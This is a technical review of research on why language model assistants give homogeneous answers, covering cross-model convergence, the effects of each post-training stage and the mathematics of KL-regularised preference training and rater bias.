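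Models that don't give the most common answer tend to give the same alternative. When asked for an inventor, most models said Edison, and 95% of the other answers were Tesla. Mustard made up 91% of the condiments other than ketchup, and broccoli made up 83% of the vegetables other than carrot. When two assistants disagree, they have therefore often given the two most common answers, and a third assistant is unlikely to give a different one.

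Parikh also tested whether models from the same developer resemble each other. No pair shared significantly more rare answers than the two models' overall tendencies would predict, although 96 prompts provide little evidence about any one pair. Across all the models, however, there was a family resemblance. For 56 of 93 models, the closest match was from the same family, compared with about 43 in simulations that kept each model's tendency to give rare answers but redrew the particular words. A rival's assistant is therefore a slightly better source of different answers than another model from the same company.

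### How people answer the same questions

Parikh compared the models' answers with those of American undergraduates in 20 of the census categories, and the models' answers were more concentrated in 18 of them. Oak made up 95% of the trees the models named and 31% of those the students named. On average, the most common answer accounted for 69% of the models' answers and 36% of the students'.

The models also rarely gave some answers that are common among people. When asked for a fruit, 14% of the students named orange first, but it appeared only 3 times in 828 model answers. Tomato made up 11% of the students' vegetables and 0.2% of the models'. The models may leave out tomato because it is botanically a fruit, as Parikh points out, but that would not explain why orange is so rare.

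In the comparison with one vote per model, which covered 14 categories, 92% of the models' votes went to an answer that at least one student had also given. The models' votes were more concentrated, with the top answer taking 75% of them, compared with 34% of the students'. The two groups had the same top answer in only 5 of the 14 categories.

The pattern reversed when the question asked for a country. Most students named the United States, while the models' answers were spread over Japan, France, Canada and others. The students shared a nationality, and a group from many countries would probably have varied much more, so the human baseline depends heavily on who supplies it. The procedures also differed. Students listed as many examples as they could and Parikh used the first, while each model gave only one word. The 20 categories also over-represent those with an obvious best example,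 where models' answers are most uniform.

*We're Different, We're the Same* (Wenger and Kenett, 2025) compares 22 models with 102 people, recruited online, on three standard creativity tests. In the Alternative Uses Test, the participant lists creative uses for an everyday object such as a fork. In Forward Flow, the participant starts from a given word and writes the next word that comes to mind, up to 20 times. In the Divergent Association Task, the participant lists ten words that are as unrelated as possible.

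For the main comparison, Wenger and Kenett kept only seven models, each from a different developer, so that closely related models would not inflate the similarity. They joined each participant's answers to a task into one text, computed its embedding and measured the cosine distance to the embeddings of the other participants' texts. The effect size is the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation, and psychologists usually call 0.8 a large effect.

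| Test | Average distance between models | Average distance between people | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternative Uses | 0.459 | 0.738 | 2.2 |
| Forward Flow | 0.534 | 0.835 | 2.0 |
| Divergent Association | 0.665 | 0.819 | 1.4 |

The models' individual answers were about as original as the people's. The models scored slightly higher on two tests and slightly lower on Forward Flow. Judging each assistant alone would not reveal that the others were producing very similar lists.

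Part of the gap on Alternative Uses came from the form of the answers. Models tended to write phrases where people wrote single words, and similar phrasing makes embeddings more similar. Wenger and Kenett reworded the prompt to bring the lengths closer, and in one analysis they kept only the one-word uses. The distances then rose to 0.708 for models and 0.850 for people, which cut the gap by about half but left a large effect. Every answer in the other two tests is a single word, so phrasing cannot explain the difference there.

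In this study, five models from Meta's Llama family were barely more alike than unrelated models, with an average distance from one another of 0.441 compared with 0.445. The census found stronger evidence of family resemblance, but it could detect rarer shared answers and included many more models.

Some participants may have used a chatbot to write their answers, which would have made the human group look less varied than it was. Wenger and Kenett removed 12 suspicious participants and compared the rest with people earlier researchers had tested in person, mostly before chatbots were common. The earlier participants varied somewhat more on one test and somewhat less on the other two, so the online sample was not unusual. A more serious limitation is that the models are old, from the generation of GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5. PNAS Nexus published the study in March 2026 as *Large language models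 are homogeneously creative*.

### Whether newer models are more alike

Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, looked for a trend in 68 models that twelve providers released between March 2023 and July 2026. Each model answered the Alternative Uses Test for ten objects and the 100 Infinity-Chat requests, once each. The team arranged the 27 months that had a release into nine successive periods of three. Within each period they measured the embedding distance between models from different providers, and then fitted a straight line:

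d = α + βb + ε

Here d is the average distance between two models, b is the period number (1 to 9), and ε is the part of d the line does not explain. The slope β is the average change in d from one period to the next. It was −0.0139 for Alternative Uses, where the distance fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40, and −0.0017 for the Infinity-Chat requests, where it fell from about 0.34 to just above 0.32.

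The direction of the trend did not depend on which models represented each provider. Patel and colleagues refitted the line 1,000 times, each time with one randomly chosen model per provider in each period, and the slope was always negative. But the decline on real requests was small and was most visible among models released since 2025. The larger decline comes from a single psychological test that counts the whole list of uses as one text, so a change in the usual length or format of the lists could have contributed to it.

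This result is also hard to read as convergence between rivals because the team took one response per model, so the distance between two models includes the variation within each. For cosine distance, the average distance between two models' responses is the mean of their two within-model distances plus a part that depends on how far apart their average embeddings lie. If each model became more repetitive, the total would shrink even if the models' typical answers stayed equally far apart. In Qiu and colleagues' data, within-model variation accounts for more than half of the total distance (0.101 of 0.176).

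Qiu and colleagues separately measured variation within and between 15 open-weight models, which anyone can download. The sample had one release per year from each of five model families from 2024 to 2026. Distances between responses from the same model changed significantly on 22 of the 25 measures and fell on 17 of those. Distances between responses from different models changed significantly on 21 measures and rose on 14 of those. The newer models were therefore more repetitive but less like one another in many respects.

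The measures of content give conflicting results on the second trend. The embedding distance between models fell by 10%, consistent with Patel and colleagues' finding, but the distance by sentence matching rose by 9.6%. Newer models may be converging on the same general approach to a request while differing more in the particular points they make. The choice of measure matters because sentence matching agreed better with human judgements of meaning. Five families of fairly small models are a narrow base for a claim about the whole field, and the releases within a family also differed in size and design.

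The census results are also mixed. Across 58 models from six major providers, surprisal tended to fall with later releases (rank correlation −0.27). When Parikh compared small models only with small ones and flagships only with flagships, the correlation weakened to −0.12, which chance could easily produce, so the field as a whole shows no clear trend. GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen models did become more conventional over time. For example, GPT-3.5 scored 2.06 bits and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 1.24. DeepSeek's scores rose and fell, and its v3.2 was among the most unusual models in the census.

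Claude models at first followed the decline, falling from 2.29 for Claude 3 Haiku to the census minimum of 1.00 for Claude Opus 4.5. Some later models scored higher, with Opus 5 at 1.67, Fable 5 at 1.76 and Sonnet 5.5 at 1.98. Parikh noticed this reversal only after seeing the data and treats the analyses that depend on it as exploratory. Three other recent releases, Sonnet 5, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5, scored between 1.19 and 1.35, so their answers stayed close to those of other models.

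## Where in training the answers converge

Researchers can look for the stage of training that narrowed an assistant's answers by giving the same prompts to checkpoints, copies of the model that some developers publish after every stage. They need these copies because the finished assistant doesn't show where the narrowing happened. Most of this work uses OLMo and Tülu 3, two open model families from the Allen Institute for AI. The usual version of both goes through SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with rewards from a program that checks answers. OLMo has its own base model, while Tülu 3 starts from Meta's Llama 3.1.

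Earlier studies mostly compared finished models and tended to attribute the lack of diversity to alignment, a loose term for training a model to be helpful and safe. *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models* (Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran, 2025) found that models wrote overwhelmingly positive reviews even of books that had divided human reviewers, and identified alignment as the likely cause. *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea* (Murthy, Ullman and Hu, 2025) compared five pairs of models on tasks such as choosing a colour to go with a word. The model with preference training generally gave less diverse answers than the other model in its pair. But some pairs also differed in their SFT data, so the comparison could not isolate the effect of preference training.

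### Similarity after each stage

Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, sent each of the 100 Infinity-Chat requests 50 times to the checkpoints of four models. Responses were already similar after SFT. For OLMo 3 7B, the average cosine similarity was 0.79 after SFT, 0.82 after DPO and 0.83 after reinforcement learning. The ranking of requests by how uniform their responses were also changed little during training, with rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.99 between successive stages.

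Fortier and colleagues conclude that answers have already converged before preference training begins. Their figures support this better for OLMo than for Tülu. The 8B Tülu model scored 0.71 after SFT and 0.80 after DPO, and the 70B model went from 0.73 to 0.82. A score of 0.71 is weak evidence of repeated ideas because it is no higher than the null comparison by Schaeffer and colleagues. That comparison used other models, so it is only a rough guide. The experiment also has no scores for the base models, which need different prompts, so it can't show how much SFT changed.

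Parikh did include base models, and gave each checkpoint the census's 96 one-word prompts 20 times. For OLMo 3.1 32B, surprisal fell from 5.88 bits in the base model to 2.44 after SFT, then only to 2.18 after DPO and 2.15 after reinforcement learning. The share of answers that matched the most common census answer rose from 23% to 54% at SFT and ended at 57%. Over the same training, the average entropy of the model's own answers fell from 3.19 bits to 1.35 and then to 1.09, or about nine, two and a half, and two effective answers.

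Part of the drop from 5.88 to 2.44 bits at SFT comes from the model learning to answer the prompt at all, not from its answers converging. A base model may continue the prompt instead of answering it, and a stray word from the continuation gets a very high surprisal score.

### What the base model already favours

To get around this problem, Parikh read the models' probabilities directly instead of sampling answers. For each category, he compared the probabilities that a checkpoint gave to about six of the most common census answers. The base models ranked the most common census answer first in 56% to 68% of categories, while chance would give 17%. For OLMo 3.1 32B, the figure was 68% both before and after SFT, but SFT strengthened the preference, raising the top answer's share of the probability among the candidates from 44% to 58%.

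So the base model already leaned toward "oak" before assistant training. But the readout compares only answers that assistants commonly give, and the base model might have put more probability on an answer outside that list.

Fortier and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by prompting base models to write metaphors about time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope. The plainest prompt was "Here is a metaphor about time: time is", and the completions varied, comparing time to things as different as a rubber band and a worm. When the prompt began with "Sure! Happy to help.", as an assistant might, most of the variety disappeared. Llama 3.1 8B compared time to a river in 87% of samples, while OLMo 3 7B and Qwen3 8B compared it to a thief in 85% and 76%. All three models most often compared doubt to a shadow and language to a bridge.

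Showing the base model a few example metaphors had much the same effect, but the choice of examples mattered. After three well-known metaphors, 82% of Llama's metaphors for time were rivers and 17% were thieves. After three less conventional ones, only 27% were rivers, and most of the rest were spread over 26 other images. A base model can evidently produce either narrow or varied output, depending on the context. An assistant's opening words may simply signal that a conventional answer is coming.

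These tests do not establish how the preferences arose. Fortier and colleagues did not examine the base models' pretraining text. They suggest that Qwen3 needed less prompting to converge because its pretraining text contained more assistant-style examples. If so, some preferences that look natural in recent base models may come from earlier assistants' answers.

In *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics*, Samanta, Holtzman and West (2026) asked models for random choices, such as a dice roll or a digit. They started the model's reply in 100 different ways, from "drum roll" to stiffly formal phrases, and drew 2,000 valid answers after each. In the base models, the answers depended heavily on the opening. One opening produced mostly 7s, for example, and another mostly 1s. After SFT, every opening led to nearly the same spread of answers, which closely matched what the base model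 had produced after one particular opening.

DPO and reinforcement learning then moved more probability onto the numbers that were already common in that spread. Samanta and colleagues compare the process to a liquid crystallising around a seed, which here is one of the base model's distributions. They chose the seed by searching 100 candidates for the closest match to the SFT model's output, so some resemblance was likely, but the seed was much closer to that output than to the base model's other distributions. The pattern was weaker for numbers from 1 to 500, and they could not find a seed for open-ended requests such as naming a colour.

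### What SFT can add

If SFT only brings out preferences the base model already has, its content should matter little. Fortier and colleagues tested this by training the Llama 3.1 8B base model themselves on 950 general examples from LIMA, a small SFT collection, and 30 metaphors that taught the format "[topic] is a [image]". None of the 30 was about the five test topics or used the images expected for them. The most common image for a topic still accounted for 39% of the trained model's metaphors on average. These images again included a river for time, a photograph for nostalgia and a shadow for doubt.

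The researchers then added one metaphor for each test topic to the training data. When the added metaphor used the image that the model already favoured, that image's average share rose from 39% to 69%. When it used the sixth most common image, that image reached only 1% to 12%, depending on the topic. When it used an implausible image, such as "time is a sandwich", the model did not adopt it even after 14 passes over the examples, and still compared time to a river.

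Fortier and colleagues conclude that SFT can amplify convergence but not introduce it. Their follow-up weakens the second half of that claim, because the model learned to use the sandwich metaphor when the training set contained five to seven copies of it. Seven copies are less than 1% of about a thousand examples, and a commercial SFT set could easily contain a phrase or an opinion at that rate.

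SFT can also reverse a model's existing preference when the examples all favor the opposite one. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) used multiple-choice questions about everyday decisions, with options reflecting opposite sides of a cultural difference such as individualism versus collectivism. They trained models to always choose the same side. Within a small fraction of the first pass through the data, the models chose that side on nearly all new questions, including ones about work and family, topics left out of the training. This happened even when the starting model had leaned the other way.

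The two experiments are compatible. Dierking and colleagues gave many consistent examples and asked for one of two reasonable answers, whereas Fortier's team gave one example of an answer that hardly anyone would expect. SFT therefore seems able to change which of several plausible answers a model gives, and can establish an implausible one with some repetition.

The word "serendipity" may be an example of this. Parikh prompted each OLMo 3.1 32B checkpoint with "Pick a word" about 200 times. The base model never answered "serendipity", but after SFT it was the most common answer, at 14%. The SFT data includes synthetic examples in which a simulated tool returns random words, and it returns "serendipity" most often (21 times). This is only a correlation and doesn't show that those examples caused the answer. The word's share then fell to 7% after DPO and 2% after reinforcement learning, so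 OLMo's training does not explain why other companies' assistants choose it so often.

### Machine-written examples and narrow sources

Language models now write much of the text used for SFT, and a model trained on one assistant's answers may inherit that assistant's habits. Karouzos and colleagues examined this in Olmo 3 7B, which has three lines of post-training. The Think line trained the model to reason at length, using about 2.3 million examples written by two models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The Instruct line trained it to answer directly, using about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources, including several GPT models. The RL-Zero line skipped SFT and DPO and applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model.

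The team sampled 16 outputs per prompt on 15 tasks, including summaries, mathematics, stories and contested opinions, and measured the average embedding distance between them. The table shows the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

| Line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
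| RL-Zero | not used | not used | −7 | 93% |

Karouzos and colleagues attribute the steep early loss of variety in the Think line to its two teachers. They say DPO had a larger effect in the Instruct line because those models still had variety to lose. Stopping the Think models from reasoning before they answered did not restore the lost variety, so the reasoning format is not the cause.

The comparison is less clean than it looks in the table, because Instruct training starts from the Think model after its SFT. The 38% loss is the net result of a 62% fall in the first round and a partial recovery in the second, which brought in broader data. The recovery gives some support to the idea that varied sources help, but part of it may come from retraining a narrowed model on any new material. The two lines also finished at almost the same level.

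The 93% for RL-Zero also needs careful interpretation, because reinforcement learning without the other stages kept the variety but did not produce a comparable assistant. The RL-Zero models answered 50% to 61% of grade-school mathematics questions correctly, against 93% for the finished Think model. A language model judge preferred their stories to the base model's only about half the time, while it preferred the Think and Instruct stories more than 97% of the time.

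Schaffelder and Gatt (2025) directly compared human and machine-written training examples in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 models on answers to the same set of questions, written by people, by one Llama model or by four different models. They then measured how predictable the fine-tuned models' outputs were to the original Llama, using perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing among at each step. For the 8B model, the original's own outputs scored 1.30. Training on answers from the same model lowered this to 1.26, answers from four small models raised it to 1.38, and human answers raised it to 2.68.

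Human examples therefore moved the model furthest from its earlier behavior, while answers from a single model reinforced that behavior. But high perplexity can come from an unfamiliar style as well as from a wider range of ideas, and these models had been post-trained before the experiment.

Human-written examples do not guarantee variety either, so the source of the examples is only part of the explanation. In *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (November 2026), SFT and DPO on teachers' own writing generally made a model's teaching only slightly more varied. Feedback on essays was the exception, but there the model overused questions, which appeared in 41.5% of its comments compared with 27% of the teachers', and its vocabulary became more repetitive. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) reports that ordinary SFT reduced variety of meaning more in larger models,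 although a modified form of SFT avoided most of the loss.

### Lost errors and real narrowing

Some of the diversity lost in training is variety in mistakes, which isn't worth keeping. Suppose a base model solves a problem correctly in 8 of 16 samples and makes a different mistake in each of the other 8. A trained model that is right all 16 times will look less diverse, even if it still uses every valid method.

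Karouzos and colleagues separated the two effects on six tasks with checkable answers by measuring diversity over all outputs and again over only the correct ones. If a drop in diversity persists among the correct outputs, the model has narrowed its range of good answers. If it disappears, the model has mostly stopped making varied mistakes. On a test of following precise instructions, 83% of the drop persisted. The share was 57% to 64% in mathematics, and 38% and less than 10% on two programming tests.

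One way to improve a model's accuracy is to ask it the same question many times and take the most common answer. The narrowing among correct answers makes this method less useful. With 16 samples, it raised the base model's accuracy on grade-school mathematics by 24 percentage points but the Think model's by only 0.4, partly because the Think model was already right 93% of the time. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the method made every model less accurate because the samples often agreed on the misconception.

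Stories and contested opinions have no correct answer to filter by, so this separation isn't possible for them. On prompts about values, SFT in the Think line removed 78% of the base model's diversity. On story prompts, the Vendi score, which measures the effective number of different outputs, fell from 6.9 in the base model to about 2.6 in both finished assistants.

Readers might not notice this convergence, because the stories became more varied in wording as they became more similar in content. On the story prompts, the Think model's score for variety of word sequences rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while its embedding diversity fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Part of the rise in word variety may be due to the base model repeating itself, which base models can do at low temperatures. The team sampled every model at a temperature of 0.6, but the recommended setting for the base model is 1.0.

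### How much preference training adds

The strongest case that preference training makes answers converge is in *The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026). Liu drew ten answers to each of 200 TruthfulQA questions from three checkpoints: the Mistral 7B base model, a version after SFT, and Zephyr, which adds DPO. A program grouped answers that shared enough pairs of adjacent letters. The share of questions for which all ten answers fell into one group was 0% for the base model, 1.5% after SFT and 4.0% after DPO. Liu concludes that DPO, not SFT, causes answers to collapse into one group.

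With 200 questions, those percentages amount to three questions after SFT and eight after DPO. But the average number of groups per question fell from 9.28 to 8.63 at SFT and to 8.01 at DPO, so each stage reduced it by about the same amount. A question counts as collapsed only when no differences remain among its answers, so the collapse rate doesn't reflect earlier losses of diversity.

The results of grouping also depend on the answers' length and wording. When Liu let a Qwen3 assistant write up to 200 tokens instead of 40, its collapse rate fell from 32% to 8%. On the full set of 790 questions, grouping by letter pairs put all the answers in one group for 40% of questions, while grouping by embeddings did so for 79%, so the letter pairs missed many answers that made the same point in different words. The collapse rate rose far more in Qwen3 14B than in Zephyr, from 1% in the base model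 to 28.5% in the assistant, but Qwen3's developer has not published the SFT checkpoint.

Tülu 3 8B allows a more direct comparison, because three of the studies tested it with different prompts and measures.

| Measurement on Tülu 3 8B | Base | After SFT | After DPO | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity on open requests (Fortier and colleagues) | – | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Entropy of one-word answers, in bits (Parikh) | 3.92 | 2.93 | 2.88 | 3.00 |
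| Groups per ten factual answers (Liu) | 9.46 | 9.02 | – | 9.31 |

Lower similarity, higher entropy and more groups all indicate more variety. In both the census and Liu's count, SFT made Tülu's answers less varied, and the later stages changed little or slightly reversed the loss. On open requests, however, DPO made responses considerably more alike. These results conflict even though they concern the same model, but the prompts differ. DPO may narrow the ideas in long responses without affecting short answers. It may also give long responses a common layout and tone, which would raise their cosine similarity even if the ideas stayed as varied. Sorting the same responses by idea at each stage would help resolve the conflict.

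### Pretraining, SFT or preference training

The main evidence that convergence begins in pretraining is the probability readout and the prompted metaphors. Both show which answers a base model favours, and they give good reason to think that many of an assistant's most common answers were already among the base model's most likely. They do not show that pretraining makes convergence inevitable, because the same base models gave varied answers under other prompts.

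Two DeepSeek models in the census show how much answer diversity can change after the base model is trained. V3-0324 and V3.2 descend from the same base model, and Parikh found no separate pretraining run in the release documents. V3-0324 gave the same answer all eight times in 35 of the 96 categories, while V3.2 did so in only 7. Their surprisal scores were 1.61 and 3.23 bits, respectively.

The evidence that supervised fine-tuning (SFT) reduces diversity more than any other training stage is strongest for one-word answers, random choices and the Think line of Olmo 3. It comes from comparing samples taken before and after SFT, though a base model is hard to question fairly. The evidence that narrow, machine-written data causes the loss is weaker, because the experiments changed the format or the starting model along with the source of the data.

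Preference training clearly adds to the narrowing in some models. It did so in Zephyr and the Instruct line, and in Kirk and colleagues' summarising experiment, RLHF substantially reduced the diversity of a model that had already been through SFT. A preference objective can turn a small advantage for one answer into a large difference in probability, so its effect depends on how much variety remains after SFT and which answers the training rewards. That would explain why DPO removed 23% of the base model's diversity in one line of Olmo 3 and 4% in the other.

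## Why preference training and reinforcement learning favour one answer

Preference training can concentrate a model's output on one answer even when people consider several equally good. One cause is the training goal developers set, which has an exact mathematical solution. Another is the ratings, because people tend to prefer familiar text and often disagree with one another.

### The objective and its solution

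Reinforcement learning needs a reward R(y) for each possible answer y to a request. It comes from a reward model or from a checking program, which may give 1 to a correct answer and 0 to a wrong one. A model trained on the reward alone could drift into odd text that happens to score well, so developers subtract a penalty for moving away from the reference model. The training then maximises

J(π) = E_π[R(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

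Here π(y) is the probability that the model in training gives answer y, and π_ref(y) is the probability that the reference model gives it. E_π[R(y)] is the average reward of the model's answers. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart the two sets of probabilities are:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ_y π(y) ln [π(y) / π_ref(y)]

The divergence is zero when the trained model gives each answer the same probability as the reference model does. It grows as the trained model shifts probability onto answers that the reference model rarely gives. The number β sets the penalty per unit of divergence.

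GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, asked what a model would look like if training reached this goal perfectly. The solution, which earlier researchers had derived, is

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(R(y)/β) / Z

The first factor is the reference model's probability for the answer. The exponential factor raises the probability of high-reward answers, more steeply when β is small. Dividing by Z, the sum of the numerator over all answers, makes the probabilities add up to 1.

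A short calculation shows why this is the solution. Substituting π* into the objective gives

J(π) = β ln Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term does not depend on the model being trained, and a divergence is never negative, so J is highest when π equals π*. The rewards, the reference model and β therefore fix the target before training begins. DPO's derivation uses the same solution, so the analysis also applies to DPO in theory.

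### Small differences in reward

Z cancels when we compare the probabilities of two answers:

π*(y1) / π*(y2) = [π_ref(y1) / π_ref(y2)] · exp((R(y1) − R(y2)) / β)

Suppose the reference model gives two answers equally often, and their rewards are 0.6 and 0.5. The table shows how much the solution favours the first answer at different values of β.

| β | Probability of the first answer relative to the second | First answer's share of the two |
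|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 times | 52% |
| 0.1 | 2.7 times | 73% |
| 0.01 | about 22,000 times | 99.995% |
| 0.001 | about 2.7 × 10^43 times | practically 100% |

GX-Chen and colleagues describe 0.001 as a commonly used value of β. Only the size of reward differences relative to β matters, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that if the penalty's weight, β, is above zero, every answer the reference model can give keeps some probability, and concludes that the penalty prevents mode collapse. The proof only rules out collapse in which an answer's probability falls to exactly zero. An answer could still become so unlikely, such as one in 10^43, that it would never appear in practice.

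A larger β does not guarantee variety either. In one example from GX-Chen and colleagues, two good answers have rewards of 1 and 0.75, but the reference model is 6.7 times as likely to give the lower-reward one. The solution gives them equal probability only when β is about 0.13. The higher-reward answer gets about 20% of their combined probability when β is 0.5, 65% when β is 0.1 and almost all of it when β is 0.01. With many good answers, a single β will rarely balance them all.

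Collapse can therefore be the correct solution to the objective. When the target distribution puts nearly all its probability on one answer, a better training algorithm brings the model closer to collapse. Researchers often blame collapse on too little exploration or a poor training algorithm, and these sometimes contribute.

The direction of the KL divergence is another common explanation, but GX-Chen and colleagues point out that the reasoning behind it does not carry over to language models. Textbooks describe KL(π ‖ π_ref) as "mode seeking" because a simple model fitted with it tends to settle on one peak of a complicated target. A language model is flexible enough to match a target with several peaks. Using KL(π_ref ‖ π) in the penalty instead changes the solution, but the new solution can also be narrow.

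### Equal rewards

If two answers have the same reward, the exponential factor is 1 and the ratio of their probabilities is the same as in the reference model. Suppose a reference model solves a problem by one valid method 15 times as often as by another, and the checking program gives both a reward of 1. The optimal policy makes wrong answers less likely, but it keeps the 15-to-1 ratio between the two valid methods at every value of β.

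In practice the imbalance can grow. GX-Chen and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, to produce a random number, 1 or 2, with a reward of 1 for either. In all but one of the ordinary training runs, the model ended up giving only one number, usually 1, which the starting model already gave more often. The formula cannot explain the runs that ended with 2, because with equal rewards its solution never favours the answer that the reference model gives less often.

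Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, offer an explanation based on the course of training. A model learns from the answers it samples, so a common correct answer gets more reinforcement than a rare one. They analyse a simplified case without the penalty, in which p_i is the current probability of answer i and a_i is its reward minus the model's average reward:

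d/dt ln(p_i / p_j) = p_i a_i − p_j a_j

Suppose a model gives one correct answer 40% of the time, another correct answer 20% of the time and wrong answers otherwise. The average reward is 0.6, so a is 0.4 for both correct answers. The right-hand side is 0.16 − 0.08 = 0.08, so the more common answer's lead grows even though both earn the same reward. If the other answer happened to lead early in training, the same process could favour it instead, which might explain the runs that ended with 2.

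Sinha and colleagues call collapse inevitable under this objective, but the formula implies that the drift slows once nearly all the model's answers are correct, because a correct answer is then barely better than average and a is close to zero. The penalty also pulls the ratio back towards the reference model's, though only weakly when β is small. Still, in one of their tests, a grid with four equally good regions, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm put most of its probability on one region, even with a bonus for spreading out.

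### Raters who prefer familiar text

In preference training, the rewards come from people's judgements. The paper *Verbalized Sampling* proposes that these judgements contain a typicality bias, meaning that raters prefer familiar text to unusual text of the same quality. The idea draws on older findings in psychology. For example, people tend to like things more after repeated exposure, and they judge text that is easy to process as more truthful and better written.

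The paper models the reward as

R(y) = r_true(y) + α ln π_ref(y)

plus a noise term that is the same for all answers to a request and so cancels out. Here r_true is how well the answer does its job. The logarithm of its probability under the base model stands for familiarity, and α is the strength of the bias. Putting this reward into the solution produces a factor of exp(α ln π_ref(y) / β), which equals π_ref(y) raised to the power α/β. Combining it with the π_ref(y) already in the formula gives

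π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^γ · exp(r_true(y)/β), where γ = 1 + α/β

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". Any positive α makes γ greater than 1, which widens the gaps between the base model's probabilities.

Suppose three answers have equal true quality, the base model gives them probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and γ is 3. The cubes of these probabilities are 0.125, 0.027 and 0.008. Dividing each by their sum, 0.16, gives about 78%, 17% and 5%. The effective number of answers falls from 2.8 to 1.9. The effect resembles lowering the temperature to one third, but it applies to whole answers rather than single tokens.

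Typicality bias could also help explain why different companies' assistants give similar answers. If raters share a taste for familiar text, their preferences would push the assistants towards the same answers, especially if the base models had learned from much the same text. Quirks specific to each company's reward model would instead push the assistants towards different answers.

To test for the bias, the paper used HelpSteer, a public dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. It compared 6,874 pairs of answers to the same request that were rated equally correct, and checked whether the answer with the higher average log-probability per token was also rated more helpful. The fitted α was 0.57 when Llama 3.1 405B supplied the probabilities and 0.65 when GLM 4.5 did, both with a standard error of 0.07. The predicted chance of being rated more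 helpful was 17 to 19 percentage points higher for an answer one standard deviation more typical than its rival than for an answer one standard deviation less typical. Across all 28,283 pairs, after adjusting for correctness, α was lower, at 0.46 to 0.49.

These results show that raters favoured more predictable answers, but they don't fully isolate familiarity as the cause. Two equally correct answers can differ in clarity or organisation, and a clearer answer may also be easier to predict. In a second test, five base models gave the preferred answer a higher probability in 52% to 62% of pairs from four preference datasets. This is weaker evidence about familiarity because the test did not match the answers for quality at all.

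The fitted α also shouldn't be combined directly with a laboratory's β, because the regression used the average log-probability per token, while the formula for γ uses the log-probability of the whole answer. For answers of 200 tokens, the whole-answer log-probability is 200 times the average, so the fitted α of 0.57 must be divided by 200 before it is used in the formula. With β = 0.1, γ is then only about 1.03, rather than the 6.7 that the uncorrected α would give. With β = 0.001, it is about 3.9. A laboratory's reward model may also use a different reward scale, which would change the result. The test supports a positive α but does not establish how much real training sharpens the distribution.

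Collecting more ratings would not remove the bias if the raters share it. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) argues that even a reward model that reproduced people's preferences perfectly would also reproduce their taste for conventional answers.

Language models now provide many of the judgements, and the evidence on their taste is mixed. *One Bias After Another* (2026) suggests that reward models may favour the styles of model families common in their training data, such as Llama and Qwen, over quality. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, tested whether post-training gives a model a stronger taste for predictable stories. They asked successive checkpoints of two 7-billion-parameter families, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, which of two stories was better. Post-training raised no judge's estimated preference for the more predictable story by as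 much as one percentage point over its base model's, though the data could not rule out a rise of about five points for the pairs that differed most.

When asked which story was more creative, the trained judges no longer reliably preferred a story to the same words in random order, and one chose the scrambled version 87% of the time. Training with such a judge could reward something other than creativity, whether or not the judge favoured predictable text.

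### Raters who disagree

For the Artificial Hivemind paper, Jiang and colleagues collected human ratings of answers to open-ended requests. Twenty-five people rated each of 750 responses on a scale of 1 to 5, and 25 people compared each of 500 pairs of responses. The team checked the average ratings against scores from six reward models and four model judges, and against how predictable each response was to 56 language models. All three measures agreed less with the human ratings when the responses were similar in quality or when the raters disagreed.

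Some of this decline is probably a statistical artifact. Choosing responses with similar ratings removes the easy contrasts between good and bad ones, which lowers the correlation even if the reward model's errors stay the same size. Responses that split the raters across the whole scale tend to have middling averages, so choosing those also narrows the range of average ratings. The disputed groups were also small, with roughly 15 to 120 of the 750 responses in each.

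A reward model will usually give slightly different scores to two answers that people value equally. The exponential in the solution can turn that arbitrary difference into a strong preference for one answer.

A reward model can also favour one answer because it combines the preferences of people with different tastes. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that a standard reward model fitted to pooled comparisons ranks answers by their Borda count, the average probability that a rater prefers an answer to each of the others. The proof assumes unlimited data and randomly chosen pairs. The reward model has no information about who made each comparison, so it can't distinguish disagreement between two groups from random inconsistency.

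Suppose three people rank four kinds of bedtime story as follows.

| Rater | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | ghost story | adventure | comedy | fairy tale |
| B | comedy | adventure | fairy tale | ghost story |
| C | fairy tale | adventure | ghost story | comedy |

Adventure wins six of its nine comparisons, and each of the other stories wins four. A standard reward model fitted to these results scores adventure ln 2 (about 0.69) higher than each of the others. With β = 0.1 and a reference model that produces all four equally often, adventure becomes 1,024 times as likely as each alternative. It makes up 99.7% of the output, although nobody ranked it first.

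Adventure would be a sensible compromise if all three people had to hear the same story. An assistant can tell each of them a different one, but the pooled score contains no information about which story each person would like.

Pooling people's preferences can also override a majority. In an example from *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), three of five people like blue best, then red, then green, while the other two like red best, then green, then blue. Red wins seven pairwise comparisons and blue wins six, so the reward model scores red highest.

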